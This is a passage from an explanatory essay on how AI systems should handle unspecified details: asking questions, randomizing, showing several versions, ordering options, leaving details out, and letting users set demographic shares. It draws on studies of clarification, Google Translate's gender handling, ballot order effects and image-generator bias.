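*W* = E[Σ *U*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>] / (1 − *γ*)

where the sum covers all users. When *γ* is 0, only total utility matters, and as *γ* rises, the worst-off users count for more. One might expect a system that cares more about inequality to ask more questions. In the model it does so at first, if tastes within each cluster are fairly uniform, but as *γ* keeps rising the best number of questions falls again, eventually to zero. Each question uses up some of the user's utility and leaves fewer guesses, which makes it likelier that every guess is wrong for somebody. The diversity of outputs can also rise and then fall, because a system that hears fewer answers has less reason to give different users different things.

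Park and colleagues also prove that this system never needs to randomize. The welfare from a draw is an average over the outputs it might produce, which cannot be higher than the welfare from the best one. To reduce inequality, the system can instead hedge within one output, for example by planning a trip with some museums and some cafés. The proof applies to welfare measured ex post, after the result of the draw is known, so someone who agrees with Diamond that equal chances matter in themselves could accept it and still want a draw. Hedging also isn't possible when the only open detail is which patient gets the kidney.

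### Ten open details

Some invented figures, not taken from the paper, show how the methods compare. Suppose ten details are open, 70% of users belong to the majority cluster, and users differ from their cluster's taste on 10% of details. Both draws in the table select between two complete outputs, one typical of each cluster.

| Method | Average utility, majority | Average utility, minority | Average, all users |
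|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's typical output | 9 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Coin flip | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Frequency-matched draw (70/30) | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5.64 |
| Five details from each typical output, no draw | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One question, then guesses that match the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

After the system asks one question, nine details remain. The answer points to the right cluster 90% of the time, and the system then makes 0.9 wrong guesses on average. The other 10% of the time, it makes an average of 8.1. The overall average is 1.62 wrong guesses, so the utility is 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38.

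The coin flip makes the groups equal mostly by lowering the majority's utility, and the mixed output does the same without randomizing. Asking one question is better for both groups than either draw, though the majority would still prefer a system that always served it. Asking a second question would lower the overall average to about 6.8.

The average of 7.38 also combines unequal results. Nine users in ten give the answer typical of their cluster and end up with 8.1 on average. The tenth has an unusual taste on the detail the system asked about and ends up with 0.9. If the system always asks the same question, it will fail the same people whenever they return. Drawing the question at random would spread those failures among users.

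These results depend on the figures. Always serving the majority would give a higher average than asking one question if the majority made up more than about 80% of users, if users departed from their cluster's taste on more than about 19% of details, or if only five details were open. When a single detail is open, asking about it uses up the only point of utility available, so asking is never the better choice in this model. The model also counts every detail equally and leaves out everyone except the users, such as the people whom two charities serve or the audience for a million pictures of CEOs.

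Park and colleagues tested their ideas on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They treated each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and counted each question as equal to 0.3 wrong guesses. A simulated system asked about some kinds and guessed the most likely answers for the rest. Average utility was highest with four questions. The best number was nine when *γ* was 5, and all ten when *γ* was 10.

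This supports the claim that concern about inequality can change how much a system should ask, but the scoring is odd. Asking about everything gives each person a utility of 7. A system that assumed everybody disliked all ten kinds would make exactly two mistakes per person, so it would give everyone 8 without asking anything. That system would be useless for ordering sushi, so counting correct details is only a rough measure of what users want.

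### What questions cost

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's value as the expected utility of the best output after hearing the answer, minus that of the best output without asking. In the example with ten details, this is 8.38 − 6.6 = 1.78, before subtracting anything for the bother of being asked. The question is therefore not worth asking if it would bother the user more than 1.78 wrong guesses would.

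M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask better questions. They removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. When it could ask one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. Without questions, it recovered 14%. The researchers then asked 76 people to reproduce target pictures with an assistant's help. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the original. They also finished sooner and got closer matches, although the questions and answers were longer.

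These people could answer almost any question because they had the target in front of them. A user who needs any figure in a suit has no preference about whether the CEO is a man or a woman. If the system asks and the user replies "I don't mind", it still has to choose one or select at random.

Other users ignore questions. In one study reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only 1 of 10 participants directly answered an assistant's questions about their health, and one participant took them as rhetorical. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that results on software tasks often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions rose, because some answers were irrelevant or unusable.

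Asking users questions can lead them to check the output less carefully, even when they welcome the questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, and had an assistant ask half of them two questions before it recommended a plan. The people who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, and only 17% thought that answering took much extra effort. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the other group. They also accepted 52% of the plans that broke one of the stated requirements, while the other group accepted 39%.

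Participants were most likely to accept a faulty plan when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about. One plan respected the user's wish to install a lock without help, but the lock would arrive after the deadline. Because the plans also fitted participants' answers, the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal plan. Either way, a donor who has just told an assistant which causes matter to them may be less inclined to check the charity it names.

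### Showing both versions

Showing several outputs lets users choose without having to describe their preferences first. Google Translate has done this since 2018 for some sentences that leave a person's gender open. In Turkish, "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", but the service used to give only the masculine version. For nurses, it usually gave only the feminine one. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced that users would see both translations.

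Showing both translations was difficult. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, estimates that about 10% of Turkish queries are ambiguous in gender. The system had to detect these queries, produce a feminine and a masculine translation, and check that the two differed only in gender. If they differed in any other way, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, the user got a single default translation. Because the check was strict, pairs appeared for only about 60% of eligible queries.

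A later system started with one translation and rewrote it to change the gender. In *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, Johnson (2020) defines bias as choosing a gender when the source text doesn't specify one. By this measure, the new system reduced bias by 95% for Turkish and by at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, compared with a single default.

By that definition, tossing a coin between "he" and "she" would be no better than a fixed default, because it still picks a gender that the source text doesn't specify. This is a reasonable standard for translation. Someone who writes "o bir doktor" often has a particular doctor in mind, and a coin toss would get that doctor's gender wrong half the time. Showing both translations avoids the error, as long as the reader knows which one applies.

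In the example with ten details, showing both typical outputs would be better than asking a question. Users would take the one closer to their own taste and find about one detail wrong. If comparing the two took as much effort as answering a question, everyone would get about 8 on average instead of 7.38. Since users would be judging complete outputs, one unusual taste would no longer lead to the wrong output.

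This works because the example has only two main kinds of taste. Showing every combination of three details with two options each takes eight versions, and ten such details would take 1,024. Explanations can help people choose from a longer list. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) describes a Google Translate feature that offers alternative phrasings of an idiom, with tips on when to use each. But if two charities are equally good, the system has no such tip to offer.

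### Which version comes first

Any list must also have an order. Google orders its paired translations alphabetically by gender label, so in English "feminine" always comes before "masculine". This is a fixed default, though a much milder one than showing a single translation.

Elections provide good evidence that order matters. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) found that candidates listed first in California city council and school board elections won office four to five percentage points more often than they would have without an order effect. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard) studied over 29,000 local elections in California with randomly assigned ballot order, and found that non-white candidates gained more votes from being first than white candidates did. US states set the order by random draws and rotation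 between districts, among other methods (Center for Civic Design, *Best Practices Ballot Order*, 2025).

An assistant that shows several options may still have to randomize their order, though less is at stake. Suppose it shows two equally good charities to 10,000 donors who each give $100, and 55% of them choose whichever is listed first. With a fixed order, the first charity would get $550,000 and the second $450,000. That $100,000 gap is much smaller than it would be if the assistant always named the same charity, and randomizing the order separately for each donor would nearly eliminate it.

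### Leaving the detail out

Text can often leave a detail out. An English sentence can avoid stating someone's gender by using "they" or by repeating a job title instead of using a pronoun. According to Ubergizmo (2018), Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions made by Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that helps finish sentences, because it saw no other way to free them completely from gender bias.

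Leaving the detail out suits a business email better than a short story, where a character without a sex, age or background may be dull. Neutral wording also doesn't control what readers imagine, so someone who thinks of CEOs as men may still picture a man. For some requests, the detail is the whole answer. A charity recommendation, for example, has to name a charity.

Pictures can leave out much less. A CEO could appear in silhouette or from behind, but a portrait needs a face, and the face will have some skin tone. The system that Nizam and Davis built for image generators offers a "demographically neutral" setting, but by default it only weights skin types equally, so a user who asks for a single picture still gets one skin type.

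### Letting the user set the shares

Nizam and Davis also tested how closely pictures follow a target set in their system. In their main test, an image generator without the system gave 69% of people in high-status jobs, such as judges and surgeons, the second-lightest skin type, and fewer than 2% either of the two darkest. With a target of equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, these figures became 27% and 30%. The error, measured as the sum of squared gaps from equal shares, fell by 77% on average across all 30 jobs. For the other three generators, the reduction ranged from 69% to 91%.

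Adding words to a prompt isn't enough to get this right. Two earlier methods made the shares more lopsided than they were with no correction. Nizam and Davis think this happened because asking for dark skin changed the pictures a lot, while asking for light skin changed them very little.

The control can be set to favor any group. When the researchers set a target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs, 86% of the pictures showed people with the darkest skin type. They meant this as a stress test, but they acknowledge that users could exclude groups in the same way.

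User-set targets also change the overall pattern very little if most users keep the default. Suppose the default shows women as 33% of CEOs, and one user in ten changes it to 50%. If everyone makes the same number of pictures, women will be 34.7% of the CEOs shown.

### When there is nobody to ask

Suppose a shop generates 10,000 product pages overnight, each with a picture of a customer, while nobody is awake to answer questions or compare versions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a similar position, giving them 48 tasks in several versions, some with vague or missing information, and not replying to any questions. When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57 percentage points less often than with full instructions, partly because some stopped to ask. When the restrictions were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that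 respected the intended restrictions fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have helped them finish some of the incomplete tasks but would not have prevented most of these violations.

An agent can at least state its assumption and continue, so someone can correct it later. According to *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, research agents that recognized a gap usually stated an assumption instead of asking. This works well for one report, but nobody is likely to read 10,000 stated assumptions.

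The shop could also generate several pictures for each page and have another AI model choose. But the order of the options affects AI models too. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents chose the first of two products in 56.3% of trials. In one test in *When the Judge Acts* (2026), an AI judge picked the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for an even spread. Changing the order changed its choice for 62.7% of prompts. Shuffling the images would keep the first one generated from always having the advantage, but the choice would then depend partly on chance, with odds nobody had set.

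People are no more reliable than AI models at choosing from long lists. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people choosing from a randomly ordered list favoured early positions far more than most models did.

The shop's owner can still answer one question before going to bed: what mix of customers should the pictures show? A short program can then pick each customer's details at random, using that mix as the probabilities, and the owner can count the results in the morning.
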